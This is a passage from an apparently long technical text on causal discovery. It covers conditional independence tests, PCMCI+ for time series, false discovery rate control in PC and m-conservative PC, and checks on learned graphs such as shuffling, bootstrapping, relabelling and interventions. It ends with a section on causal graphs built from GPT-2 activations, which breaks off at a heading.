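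The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) looks for any kind of relation between X and Y that remains given Z. X and Y are independent given Z exactly when f(X, Z) and g(Y, Z) have zero covariance for every pair of functions f and g that average zero at every value of Z. The GCM checks one such pair, the residuals. KCI checks a very large family of functions at once by using a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two rows. This requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of rows, or 100 million entries for 10,000 rows, so KCI is slow in an algorithm that runs thousands of tests. Its error-rate guarantee is also only pointwise, like PC's convergence guarantee.

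Another approach estimates conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. A test that Jakob Runge published in 2018 estimates it from the distances between neighbouring rows. The test then compares this estimate with the values expected under conditional independence, which it gets by shuffling X among rows with similar values of Z. Cai and colleagues note that the theoretical distribution of the test statistic is unclear. If the nearest rows are not very similar, shuffling also breaks the real relation between X and Z, which makes the comparison invalid.

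Older proposals run a flexible regression and then test whether the residuals are independent in every respect, not just uncorrelated. This works for the squared cause but not for the turbulent shares, whose residuals are dependent in size. With enough rows and well-fitting regressions, the tests behave as follows:

| Data | X and Y given Z | Fisher's z | GCM | Independence of residuals | KCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
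| X = Z² + noise, Y = Z² + noise | independent | false edge | correct | correct | correct |
| X = Z · noise, Y = Z · noise | independent | false edge in 26% of samples | correct | false edge | correct |
| Y = XZ + noise | dependent | usually misses it | misses it | correct | correct |

### Why no test works for all continuous data

KCI gets all three cases right in large samples, but Shah and Peters prove that even a very flexible test needs assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a test's false positive rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then its chance of detecting a dependence is also at most α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, so it does no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence with probability α. This holds at every sample size, even if all the values lie within a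 known range.

The proof works by storing X in the later decimals of Z. Suppose a test detects some dependence with probability above α. We then round X to six decimals, cut Z off after its sixth decimal, and append the digits of X. A row with Z = 0.314159265 and X = 0.271828 gets the new value Z = 0.314159271828. No value moves by more than about a millionth, so the test should give the same result as on the original data in almost every sample. But the new Z contains X, so X adds no information about Y once Z is known, which makes X and Y independent given Z. The test still reports a dependence with probability above α, so its false positive rate is too high for this distribution.

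The full proof adds a little noise to make the new distribution continuous. To handle tests whose results depend erratically on distant decimal places, it also shows that at least one of many ways of hiding the digits works.

This problem has two important exceptions. If Z is categorical, it has no spare decimals, and the analyst can test X and Y separately within each category. If the distribution of X given Z is known, for example because an experimenter assigned X at random, valid tests with real power also exist. Unconditional independence tests don't have this problem either, because as long as the rows are independent, shuffling one column shows what the data would look like if X and Y were independent.

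A test advertised as assumption-free must therefore assume something about how X and Y vary with Z, usually that rows with similar values of Z have similar distributions of X and Y. For example, the test by Cai and colleagues has to estimate the distributions of X and Y at each value of Z, and its guarantee requires these distributions to change smoothly with Z. They still call it distribution-free because its critical values don't depend on the distribution of the data and so can be tabulated in advance.

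The GCM can produce too many false positives when Z's effect is not smooth enough for the sample size. Shah and Peters let X and Y each equal exp(−Z²/2) sin(aZ) plus noise, where a larger a packs more waves into the same range of Z. For each sample size of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows, they could find a value of a at which the GCM's false positive rate was above 5%. If the regressions miss the waves completely, the residuals of X and Y have a correlation of 0.22. The GCM's advantage is that an analyst can use subject knowledge and prediction error to judge whether a regression is likely to succeed, which is easier than judging whether a kernel suits an unknown joint distribution.

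Shah and Peters compared four tests on the same data: the GCM, KCI, a residual prediction test and a test for independence of residuals. They used five models in which X and Y are independent given Z, with 50 to 400 rows and 100 datasets for each setting. The GCM kept to its nominal error rate once there were enough rows to estimate the conditional means, while the other tests had more difficulty. When they added 0.2X to Y to create a real dependence, every test except the residual prediction test detected it better as the sample grew. With only 100 datasets per setting, an observed error rate had to exceed about 11% to be clearly above 5%, so smaller excesses could have gone unnoticed.

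### How many variables to hold fixed

Flexible tests rely on finding rows with similar values of the variables held fixed, which quickly gets harder as the number of those variables grows. Suppose the variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test needs five similar rows out of 1,000. With one variable, the five rows lie within a range of 0.005. With two variables, the range is 0.07 in each, with five it is 0.35, and with ten it is 0.59. At ten variables, the rows span more than half the full range of each variable, so the test can't hold the variables nearly constant.

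The GCM avoids this if the regressions have a simple structure. For example, the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, can be accurate enough if only a few of many variables matter and their effects are linear. Otherwise the analyst can limit the size of the conditioning sets, which most PC software allows. PC then keeps any false edge that only a larger set would remove, but it runs fewer tests that are too weak to be informative.

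### Rows that are not independent

All of these tests assume that the rows are independent. Suppose X and Y are unrelated time series, and each value is 0.9 times the previous value in its series plus new noise. Both series move slowly, so if they happen to be high at the same time, they stay high together for many rows. The test counts each of these rows as new evidence, although they all come from a single coincidence.

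If the series have lag-one autocorrelations φ₁ and φ₂, the variance of their sample correlation is larger than for independent rows by a factor of about

(1 + φ₁φ₂) / (1 − φ₁φ₂).

When both are 0.9, the factor is 1.81 / 0.19, or about 9.5, so 1,000 rows carry as much information as about 105 independent ones.

| Autocorrelation of both series | Independent rows that 1,000 rows are worth | False positives at α = 0.05 |
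|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 220 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 105 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 51 | 66% |

With twenty unrelated series, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9, PC's first round leaves about 100 false edges out of a possible 190. A longer series doesn't help, because the false positive rate is still 53% with 100,000 rows. Lowering α to 0.001 only reduces it to 29%, and the corrections for multiple testing in the next section don't fix the problem because they assume valid p-values. But if only one of the two series being tested is autocorrelated, the factor is 1 and the test is valid.

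Repeated measurements cause the same problem even when they have no time order. Suppose a study measures 100 patients ten times each, and half of the variance in both X and Y comes from stable differences between patients. The variance of the correlation is 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 times what the test assumes, so the test wrongly rejects independence about 28% of the time. Averaging each patient's measurements gives 100 independent rows.

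For time series, the simplest fix is to drop rows. Keeping every tenth row of the series at 0.9 lowers the false positive rate to about 8%. Keeping every twentieth lowers it to about 5% but leaves only 50 of the 1,000 rows. Holding the previous values of both series fixed is usually better, because the test then compares only the new noise in each row, which is independent from row to row.

### PCMCI+

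Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, builds this idea into a version of PC for time series. PCMCI+ treats each variable at each time step as a separate node, up to a maximum lag, and works as follows:

1. For each variable, it looks for earlier values that might influence it. It tests each candidate while holding only the strongest of the other candidates fixed, instead of trying every subset.
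2. It then tests each remaining pair with the earlier values it found for both variables held fixed, together with subsets of their neighbours at the same time step.
3. It directs edges between time steps from earlier to later, and edges within a time step by PC's rules.

Trying every conditioning subset is harmful when autocorrelation is strong. Suppose yesterday's value of A influences today's value of B. The value of A two days ago is almost the same as yesterday's, so holding the older value fixed leaves little variation in yesterday's, and PC may delete the real edge. PC then can't hold yesterday's value fixed when it tests the older one, so it often keeps a false edge from the older value to B.

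Runge compared the two methods on simulated linear Gaussian data with five variables and 500 time steps, using α = 0.01 and averaging over 500 datasets per setting. In the setting with strong autocorrelation, each variable's coefficient on its own previous value was between 0.65 and 0.95.

| | PC, none | PCMCI+, none | PC, strong | PCMCI+, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lagged edges found | 79% | 78% | 24% | 60% |
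| False positive rate for lagged edges | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Real same-time edges correctly oriented | 43% | 41% | 14% | 70% |

Without autocorrelation, the methods perform about equally well. With strong autocorrelation, PC misses most of the real lagged edges. Its false positive rate is twice α and does not improve with longer series. PCMCI+ orients more same-time edges than it does without autocorrelation, because a variable's own past helps determine their direction. If B influences A within the same time step, A's previous value and B both point into A, forming a collider that the algorithm can detect.

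Runge offers an intuition for why PCMCI+ controls false positives, but no formal proof. In nonlinear simulations, its false positive rate was slightly too high when autocorrelation was strong. The method also assumes no unmeasured common causes, no measurement error, and causal relations that stay the same over time. It therefore doesn't protect against shared drift, so the analyst should remove any trends first.

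### Reversing the hypotheses

Even with a well-chosen test, PC deletes real edges when the evidence for them is weak. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, proposes reversing the hypotheses. The analyst chooses a threshold δ, and the null hypothesis becomes that the partial correlation is at least δ in absolute value. Clinical researchers call this an equivalence test. In its standard form at α = 0.05, PC deletes an edge only if the 90% confidence interval for the partial correlation lies entirely between −δ and δ.

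This protects analysts who use the graph to estimate the size of an effect. To estimate the effect of a pollutant on a disease, for example, they have to adjust for the common causes of both, and a graph with a missing edge may not show one of these. Malinsky proves that if the true DAG can be obtained by deleting edges from a larger DAG, any set of variables valid to adjust for in the larger DAG is also valid in the true one. Extra edges may make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, provided there are no unmeasured common causes and the arrows that belong in the graph point the right way.

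Malinsky tested the idea on dense random graphs with ten variables, each with about seven neighbours. Ordinary PC missed up to 40% of the real edges, even with α as high as 0.20 or 0.40 and thousands of rows. In one example with 6,400 rows, the true graph had 30 of the 45 possible edges. Ordinary PC at α = 0.20 returned 19 edges. The reversed version returned 38, at least eight of which must be false.

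The test keeps many more false edges when the true graph is sparse. With δ = 0.1 and twenty columns of noise, 100 rows are too few to show that any correlation is below δ, so PC keeps all 190 edges. After the first round, it keeps about 24 edges with 1,000 rows and about one with 2,000. As the sample grows, a fixed δ removes false edges due to noise, but it also removes real effects weaker than δ.

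Malinsky also considers letting δ shrink as the sample size n grows, as C/√n, and reports good results on his dense graphs with C between 1.5 and 2. In the standard form of the test, PC can never delete an edge unless C is above about 1.64. Even at C = 2, the first round would keep about 137 of the 190 noise edges at any sample size. This choice of δ is therefore unsuitable for an analyst who thinks the columns may be unrelated.

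Malinsky recommends the ordinary test for finding promising causal links to follow up, where false edges waste experiments, and the reversed test for choosing which variables to adjust for. An analyst can also run both on each pair of variables. If the ordinary test finds a dependence given every conditioning set tried, the edge is supported. If the reversed test shows that the partial correlation given some set is below δ, the data support leaving the edge out. The analyst should report a pair that meets neither condition as undecided, not as a missing edge.

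## Controlling the error rate and checking a returned graph

Even with a valid test, an analyst does not know what share of a finished graph is false. Some algorithms limit that share while they build the graph. With any other algorithm, the analyst has to estimate it afterwards.

### Why α does not bound the share of false edges

The significance level limits the share of absent edges that a test lets through. Someone reading the graph needs a different number, the share of returned edges that are false. Suppose a table has twenty columns, the algorithm finds every real edge, and each absent edge survives with probability 0.05. The false share then depends on how many real edges there are:

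| Real edges | Absent edges | False edges expected | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 9.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 180 | 9 | 47% |
| 40 | 150 | 7.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 4.5 | 4% |

The analyst doesn't know which row applies. Dividing α by the number of pairs is one solution, and it keeps the chance of any false edge below about 5%. But such a strict test misses many weak effects, and PC deletes an edge as soon as one test fails to find a dependence, so the graph can become very sparse. Jahn and colleagues give this as their reason for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead.

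### FDR procedures for edges

An FDR procedure takes one p-value for each pair of variables. PC keeps an edge only if every test of the pair finds a dependence, so the natural choice is the largest p-value among those tests. If the tests of X and Y give 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.003 and 0.02, depending on which variables are held fixed, the edge gets a p-value of 0.02. If the true graph has no edge between X and Y, and one of the tested sets separates them, the test with that set gives a p-value of 0.02 or less at most 2% of the time. The largest p-value is at least as large as the one from that test, so it is a valid p-value for the edge.

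The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sorts all N pairs by p-value. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most

k q / (N H), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N,

and keeps those k edges. Here q is the FDR the analyst is willing to accept. The factor H makes the procedure valid however the p-values depend on one another, which matters because PC's tests share columns. For twenty columns, N is 190 and H is about 5.83. At q = 0.10, a single edge needs a p-value below 0.00009 to survive on its own, but if twenty edges survive, the weakest can have a p-value of 0.0018.

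On twenty columns of noise, this procedure returns an edge in fewer than 2% of samples, whereas PC at α = 0.05 almost always does. But N has to include the pairs whose edges PC deleted. PC keeps only edges with p-values below 0.05, so if it returns ten false edges on the noise, all ten have p-values below 0.05. If the analyst then applies the procedure to those ten alone, at least one false edge survives in about 68% of samples.

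Li and Wang added false discovery rate (FDR) control to PC in 2009, applying the correction during the skeleton search (Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran, 2016, *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm*). Other methods apply it after the search, using the largest p-value for each edge, and perform about as well. They control the FDR of the skeleton if faithfulness holds and no test misses a real dependence. In practice, tests do miss dependences, which can make PC delete a true edge, and that deletion can prevent it from removing a false one.

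Strobl and colleagues' method, PC-p, also assigns p-values to edge directions. An arrow depends on several test results, so PC-p combines their p-values into an upper bound. The bound is the largest p-value if the claim requires all of the dependences to hold, and the sum if it requires only one. For p-values of 0.01 and 0.02, these rules give 0.02 and 0.03. The sum rule assumes that each test's result depends only on whether the independence it tests holds. PC-p then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to all the edges of the CPDAG. It also modifies PC to make the bounds more accurate when tests miss dependences.

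Strobl and colleagues found in experiments that PC-p estimated and controlled the FDR more accurately than the alternatives. However, *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) lists PC-p among the methods that do not control errors in edge direction. Jahn and colleagues also object that the usual definition of a false positive does not score orientation errors effectively. An analyst should therefore rely more on PC-p's edges than on the directions it assigns them.

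### What m-conservative PC adds

Jahn and colleagues' algorithm, m-conservative PC, controls the FDR as defined by FD in the first section, which counts false colliders as well as false edges. It also no longer depends on PC's shrinking list of neighbours to decide what to test. It has four steps:

1. Learn an undirected graph that connects two variables if they remain dependent when all the others are held fixed.
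2. For each pair, list every set of variables within m steps of one member of the pair in this undirected graph, and do the same for the other member.
3. Test the pair given each of these sets, take the largest p-value, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to all pairs.
4. Direct the colliders that the tests support, and mark the remaining unshielded triples as non-colliders or as ambiguous.

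In the cancellation example with X₁ to X₄, PC kept a false edge between X₃ and X₄ because it never held X₁ and X₂ fixed together. The undirected graph for that example has every edge except X₃ — X₄, so X₁ and X₂ are both one step from X₃. The algorithm therefore runs the test that PC skipped, even at m = 1.

The undirected graph can also lose a real edge through cancellation. Suppose A causes B with strength 0.36, A and B each cause C with strength 0.6, and all three have noise of variance 1. Holding C fixed creates a negative dependence between A and B that exactly offsets the direct effect, so the undirected graph has no edge between them. Setting m = 1 assumes that no edge of the true graph is lost this way. A larger m allows lost edges, as long as no group of m or more of them forms a connected subgraph with a single starting node. Jahn and colleagues found that violations of this condition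 were already rare at m = 2 in the 1,000 random models mentioned earlier, where violations of ordinary faithfulness were very common.

The last step starts with conservative PC's rule, which marks a triple as ambiguous if the middle variable is in some of its separating sets but not others. Two more rules deal with test errors. A triple that seemed settled becomes ambiguous if some choice of direction for the ambiguous triples would conflict with it. Triples also become ambiguous if they lie on a path that would make two variables dependent when they tested as independent. The output therefore always represents at least one valid DAG, whereas PC and conservative PC can return graphs whose edge directions are inconsistent with every DAG.

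### The theorem

Jahn and colleagues prove that

expected FDR ≤ (Δ + 1) α + p.

- Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph.
- α is the level the analyst chooses for the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (q above).
- p is the probability that the learned undirected graph misses at least one edge it should have.

If no variable has more than three neighbours and p is 0.01, then α = 0.05 guarantees an expected FDR of at most 4 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.21. To lower that bound to 10%, the analyst has to set α to 0.0225. At that α, the weakest edge in a graph with ten variables and fifteen edges needs a p-value below about 0.0017 in every test of the two variables it connects.

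The factor Δ + 1 is needed because one error can affect other edges. If a test wrongly keeps an edge, the edges around it may become part of a false collider. In the proof, deleting at most Δ + 1 edges for each such error is enough to leave a graph without false discoveries.

When all the columns are independent, Δ is zero. The correct undirected graph is also empty, so the learned graph can't miss an edge and p is zero too. The bound then equals α. At α = 0.05, the algorithm returns one or more edges in at most 5% of samples, even if the table has hundreds of columns.

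The guarantee requires linear effects, Gaussian noise, and valid p-values. The p-values must also stay valid whether or not the undirected graph missed an edge, which an analyst could ensure by using separate rows of data for the two steps. Only the choice of tests relies on the linear Gaussian assumption, so other kinds of data would need a different way of choosing the sets, and suitable p-values.

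Δ and p are also unknown in practice. If the analyst assumes at most three neighbours and one variable has nine, the bound at α = 0.05 is more than 0.50 instead of about 0.20. As with PC, the guarantee does not apply when there is a hidden common cause. In the earlier example where a machine's temperature influenced all twenty columns, every edge is false, but every p-value is tiny if there are enough rows.

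The theorem's bound also applies only to the DAG with the fewest false discoveries among those the output allows. A graph with ambiguous triples allows several DAGs, so an analyst who resolves the ambiguities by guessing has no guarantee for the result.

### Experiments and running time

Jahn and colleagues used m = 1 in all their experiments and recommend it as the default. On three small models built to violate faithfulness, the algorithm kept false discoveries close to zero at every sample size, while PC, conservative PC and GES all made errors.

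They also ran the algorithms on 100 random linear Gaussian models with ten variables, an average of three neighbours per variable and 1,000 rows. They compared precision (one minus the false share) and recall (the share of the true graph that an algorithm recovers) over a range of settings. The new algorithm was competitive with the others but not clearly better. To get dense graphs from it, they had to raise α above 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee, so the comparison does not test how tight the bound is.

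A third experiment used a light tunnel from the Causal Chambers, a set of laboratory devices built to test such algorithms. Each of the 10,000 rows of data recorded eleven variables, of which five were settings that a computer chose at random and six were sensor readings. The true graph is known. Some of the relations are not linear, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm was again competitive but marked many triples as ambiguous. Jahn and colleagues estimate that intervening on two of the eleven variables would resolve most of these ambiguities.

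Running time is the other cost. These are median times on a laptop for runs that finished within five minutes, with the number of timeouts out of ten in brackets:

| Variables | 1 neighbour on average | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 s | 0.2 s | 6 s (1) |
| 15 | 0.02 s | 8 s (2) | 155 s (9) |
| 20 | 0.06 s | 69 s (5) | 9 s (9) |
| 25 | 0.06 s (1) | 62 s (9) | none finished (10) |

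The orientation step is often the bottleneck, because it may have to check every combination of directions for the ambiguous triples. The number of tests also grows quickly with m. For twenty variables that each have six neighbours in the undirected graph, the algorithm runs up to about 24,000 tests at m = 1. At m = 2, it may have to condition on every possible set, which takes about 50 million tests.

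### Shuffling the columns

An analyst can run up to six checks on a graph from any algorithm, starting with the one that takes the least work. The first is to shuffle each column of the data independently and rerun the whole analysis with the same settings. Shuffling keeps each column's distribution, including skew, outliers and rare categories, but breaks every relation between columns, so any edge in the new graph is false.

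A hundred shuffles give a good estimate of the number of edges that chance produces. If the real table gives 30 edges and the shuffled tables average 9.5, up to about a third of the real graph's edges could be due to chance. If the real table gives only 12 edges, most of them could be due to chance. The analyst should also count arrowheads, because PC assigns a direction to most of the false edges it finds in noise.

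Shuffling also shows the effect of settings with no obvious error rate, such as a penalty discount or the cut-off in NOTEARS. It does not identify which edges are false, and it does not detect any kind of non-causal dependence. If a hidden gene affects both Y and Z, shuffling removes their correlation just as it would if one caused the other. The edge between them disappears from the shuffled graphs, so it seems real in the original graph. The same happens to the false edge that measurement error creates in the chain X → Z → Y.

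Ordinary shuffling also gives false reassurance when the rows are not independent. In the earlier example of twenty unrelated time series, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9, PC's first round left about 100 false edges. Shuffling also removes the autocorrelation, so the shuffled tables give only about 9.5 false edges. A better check is to rotate each series by a different random amount, moving values from its end to its beginning. This keeps nearly all of the autocorrelation, and the rotated tables also give about 100 edges. For repeated measurements, the analyst can shuffle whole patients instead of single rows.

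### Comparing with random guessing

If the true graph is known, as in a benchmark, the analyst can measure precision and recall. But random guessing can produce scores on both that would look respectable for a real algorithm. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, compared 1,000 random graphs with five nodes and seven edges with a true graph that had eight edges. The median precision was 0.86 and the median recall was 0.75.

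Petersen derives the scores to expect from guessing, ignoring the edges' directions. For ten nodes there are 45 possible edges. If 15 of them are real and a random graph has 20, then on average

- precision is 15 / 45 = 0.33, because a third of all pairs have a real edge;
- recall is 20 / 45 = 0.44, because the guess covers 44% of all pairs.

Chance precision therefore depends only on how dense the true graph is, and chance recall depends only on how many edges the algorithm returns. The number of correct guesses follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn, and averages 6.7 here. A random graph gets nine or more edges right 12% of the time, and ten or more 3.6% of the time. To beat guessing at the 5% level, an algorithm that returns 20 edges would need ten correct ones, a precision of 0.50.

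Petersen calls random guessing a negative control. Most papers compare a new algorithm only with existing ones, which doesn't show whether any of them work. Some researchers, including Deng and colleagues, now report negative controls as well. Petersen recommends simulating the random graphs to test edge directions, since the simple formulas cover only the skeleton.

This check catches benchmark scores that are high only because the graphs are dense. But beating chance is weak evidence that an algorithm can tell a cause from a confounded correlation. An algorithm that drew an edge between every strongly correlated pair would usually beat chance too, because causes tend to correlate with their effects.

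The check also needs a known graph, and few real datasets have one. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that expert knowledge is expensive and experiments are often unethical or impractical. They add that simulated data contain only the complications that researchers know how to model, and that researchers often design simulations to test their own methods. Physical testbeds such as the light tunnel avoid part of this problem because their sensors and noise are real and their builders know which parts affect which. An analyst can run a planned analysis on testbed data first to see how it handles real measurements. A good result supports the method but provides no evidence about hidden causes in the analyst's own table.

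### Resampling the rows

The analyst can use the bootstrap to find unstable edges. Each repetition draws rows from the original table, with replacement, to make a new table of the same size, and runs the algorithm on it. After a few hundred repetitions, each edge's score is the share of the resampled graphs that contain it.

Edges due to chance can score high because the resampled tables are drawn from the original rows and inherit their chance correlations. When a test at α = 0.05 finds a false edge in the original table, the z statistic is above 2.24 in absolute value half the time. In a resampled table, z varies around its original value with a standard deviation of about 1, so these edges pass the cut-off of 1.96 again at least 61% of the time. An analyst who keeps every edge that appears in most of the resampled graphs will therefore keep nearly all the chance edges.

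| Share of resampled graphs required | Original z needed | Equivalent α | False edges among twenty noise columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 0.0012 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.29 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

A strict requirement works, but for a single test it is equivalent to lowering α. Resampling is more useful for arrows, which depend on many tests at once and have no simple p-value. If the analyst also shuffles the columns in each run, resampling can show how much the result depends on their order.

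The resampled graphs also have too many edges. The bootstrap adds sampling variation to that of the original table, which doubles the variance of a correlation between noise columns. With twenty such columns, the average resampled graph has about 32 false edges after PC's first round instead of 9.5. The analyst should therefore not use the average number of edges in the resampled graphs to estimate the number in the real graph.

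Splitting the rows into two halves gives a cleaner test, because a chance correlation in one half has no influence on the other. At α = 0.05, only about 0.5 false edges among the twenty noise columns would appear in both halves. But the test has less power to detect real effects. With 1,000 rows, PC finds a lone effect of 0.1 in 89% of samples when it uses all the rows, but finds it in both halves in only 37%.

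Friedman and colleagues proposed another version in 1999, described by Strobl and colleagues. It repeatedly simulates new data from the returned graph, runs PC on the data, and counts the false edges. This estimates the FDR directly, but it is slow and requires knowing the form of the distribution.

None of these versions detects a confounded edge. With 10,000 rows, the hidden gene from the earlier example gives Y and Z a z statistic of about 10, so their edge appears in nearly every resampled graph and in both halves of the data. Data simulated from the returned graph have no hidden causes, so Friedman's version counts the edge as correct.

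### Relabelling the nodes

Under the causal Markov condition, a graph implies independences that the analyst can test. Some of these tests will fail even for a correct graph, and it is hard to know how many failures are too many. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, use randomly relabelled copies of the graph as a null model:

1. List the independences that the graph implies, test each one, and count the failures.
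2. Shuffle the variable names among the nodes, leaving the arrows in place, and count the failures again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and calculate the share of relabelled graphs with as few failures as the original, or fewer.

Relabelling keeps the number of edges and the sizes of the conditioning sets, so the comparison is fair even if the tests have too many false positives. A share below 0.05 means the graph fits significantly better than a random one of the same shape. If the share is larger, Eulig and colleagues call the graph falsified.

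The test can work only if the graph implies a distinctive set of independences. A complete graph implies none, so no data can contradict it. Eulig and colleagues also calculate the share of relabelled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original, and treat the graph as testable only if this share is small. Three variables can be labelled in only six ways, one of which gives the original graph. The share is therefore at least 1/6, so a three-variable graph is always too small to test at the 5% level.

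On three real datasets, Eulig and colleagues tested graphs that experts broadly accept:

| Dataset | Variables | Rows | Failed independence tests | Share of relabelled graphs at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 11 | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Cars | 6 | 398 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Cloud services | 39 | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

All three graphs passed, although half of the tests for the cars failed. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew the edges among only some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the real datasets, the test rejected these experts' graphs on average even when they knew the edges among 80% of the variables.

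A graph can pass and still have many errors. On the protein data, the graphs returned by LiNGAM had an average share of 0.036, so they passed. But they differed from the accepted graph by an average of about 20 edges. The accepted graph has only 19 edges, so an empty graph would have been slightly closer. The graphs from NOTEARS had an average share of 0.55 and about 53 errors.

The test also tends to favour confounded edges. If a hidden gene drives both Y and Z, the correct graph has no edge between them, so it implies an independence that the data contradict. A graph with the false edge doesn't imply that independence, so it fails one fewer check. The test cannot detect a reversed arrow either if the new graph is Markov equivalent to the old one.

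### Reusing the data

The relabelling test is much too lenient if the analyst runs it on the same rows that produced the graph. Eulig and colleagues warn that an independence can't count as evidence for a graph if the algorithm used that independence to build the graph, or if it follows from others the algorithm used.

In the example with twenty columns of noise, PC puts its 9.5 false edges where the chance correlations are. The pairs without an edge looked independent, so testing them again on the same rows produces almost no failures. In a relabelled copy, the edges move to other pairs. About nine of the chance correlations then fall between variables without an edge, and each counts as a failure. The original graph therefore has fewer failures than nearly all of its relabelled copies, although every edge in it is false.

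New rows remove this advantage because their chance correlations are between different pairs, so the original graph does no better than its copies on average. An analyst who wants to use this test on a learned graph should therefore set aside part of the data before running the algorithm. If the analyst then tries several values of α and keeps the graph that scores best on the reserved rows, the test needs other rows that played no part in that choice.

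### Checking the graph against outliers

Orchard and colleagues use a more demanding test, which checks whether a graph can explain a rare event. Suppose one service in a computer network becomes extremely slow and slows others down. If the candidate graph is right, each of the other services should behave normally given the state of its direct causes, even if that state is extreme.

The analyst first uses ordinary data to estimate how each variable depends on its supposed causes. Then, for every variable except the one where the event began, the analyst calculates the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one observed, given the values of those causes. If the graph is correct, these probabilities behave like independent p-values. Suppose the event began at A, and the probabilities for B and C are 0.0001 and 0.5. Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of about 0.0005, so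 the analyst rejects the graph. It is probably missing an arrow into B.

A single outlier can therefore be enough to check a returned graph. The test controls false positives if the estimated relations are accurate and the analyst did not select the event for being extreme. If the outlier has a single, unknown source, the analyst can repeat the test with each variable as the source and use the largest p-value.

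Orchard and colleagues applied both tests to a cloud application whose engineers know which service calls which. A common assumption is that slowness spreads from the service that receives a call to the one that makes it, so reversing the direction of the calls should give the causal graph. This graph did better than random on the relabelling test in every setting. The outlier tests rejected it more often than the significance level allows, and under heavy traffic they rejected it for almost every event. They rejected the light tunnel's graph, which should be accurate, no more often than expected.

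The cloud application results show that a graph can be much better than random and still be wrong. Eulig and colleagues suggest two reasons why a graph made by reversing the calls may be wrong. A heavy workload can slow many services at once, and a service that gets a late reply may skip its next call, which speeds up the service it would have called.

Orchard and colleagues prove that their tests can detect two kinds of error in the causes a graph assigns to a variable that the event reached. The graph may give the variable no causes that the event affected, or it may list the variable's effects as causes. The proof does not cover an extra arrow to a variable that the event never reached, so a confounded edge may still pass the tests.

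### Intervening on a few edges

The final check is to change a variable and see which others change. If Y and Z are related only because a hidden gene affects both, the edge between them can pass every earlier check, but forcing Y to change will not change Z. Intervening on Y also reveals reversed arrows, because it affects only the variables that Y causes. It can also reveal effects missing from the graph, if the analyst measures all the other variables.

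An experiment can need far fewer rows than the original study, because the analyst can make large changes to the cause. Detecting an effect of 0.1 in ordinary data takes about 780 rows for 80% power at α = 0.05. Randomly setting the cause to three standard deviations above or below its mean reduces this to about 90 rows, provided the effect stays linear over this range.

An analyst who plans to act on a particular arrow should test that arrow. To resolve ambiguous directions, Jahn and colleagues recommend intervening on the middle variable of an ambiguous triple, because this determines the direction of both edges. To estimate how much of the graph is false, the analyst should choose edges at random. If five random edges from a large graph all prove correct, the false share could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With ten edges the limit falls to 26%, and with thirty it falls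 to 10%.

An intervention can also mislead. A drug meant to block one protein may affect others, which would make a false edge seem real. If an intervention on Y alone changes Z, then Y affects Z, but the effect may pass through another variable. To show that the edge is direct, the analyst also has to hold the variables between Y and Z fixed. If Z doesn't change, Y may still affect it along two routes that cancel, or too weakly for the experiment to detect.

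## Causal discovery run on a network's activations

Researchers can record any of a neural network's activations on as many inputs as they like. They can also change an activation and see what happens, but testing every candidate edge this way takes a lot of computation when a network has tens of thousands of features. So some have run causal discovery on the recorded activations instead, as a biologist might with gene measurements. The resulting graphs can fail in all the ways described so far. But researchers know the network's architecture, which rules out some edges before they look at any data.

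### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, set out to show how concepts inside a language model depend on one another while it reasons. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, and three sets of questions: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each set, they did the following:

1. They ran 300 questions through the model and recorded the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) at layer 12, averaged over the tokens of each question.
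2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on these vectors. For each question, it keeps the 13 strongest features and sets the other 243 to zero.
3. They took the 64 most frequently active features, which gives a table with 300 rows and 64 columns.
4. They fitted a matrix of edge weights to the table by minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty and a penalty for loops.

They call the last step DAGMA-style, although their loop penalty is the matrix exponential from NOTEARS and not DAGMA's log-determinant.

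The three graphs have 226, 260 and 234 edges. To evaluate them, Meherab and colleagues define a Causal Fidelity Score. They set each of the 20 features with the most outgoing edges to zero, then divide the effect on the features it points to by the same effect for a randomly chosen feature. A score of 1 is meant to represent chance. The score averaged 5.65 over three datasets and five random seeds, compared with 3.38 for features ranked by variance, 2.48 for features ranked by activation strength, and 1.03 for random features.

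### What the fidelity score measures

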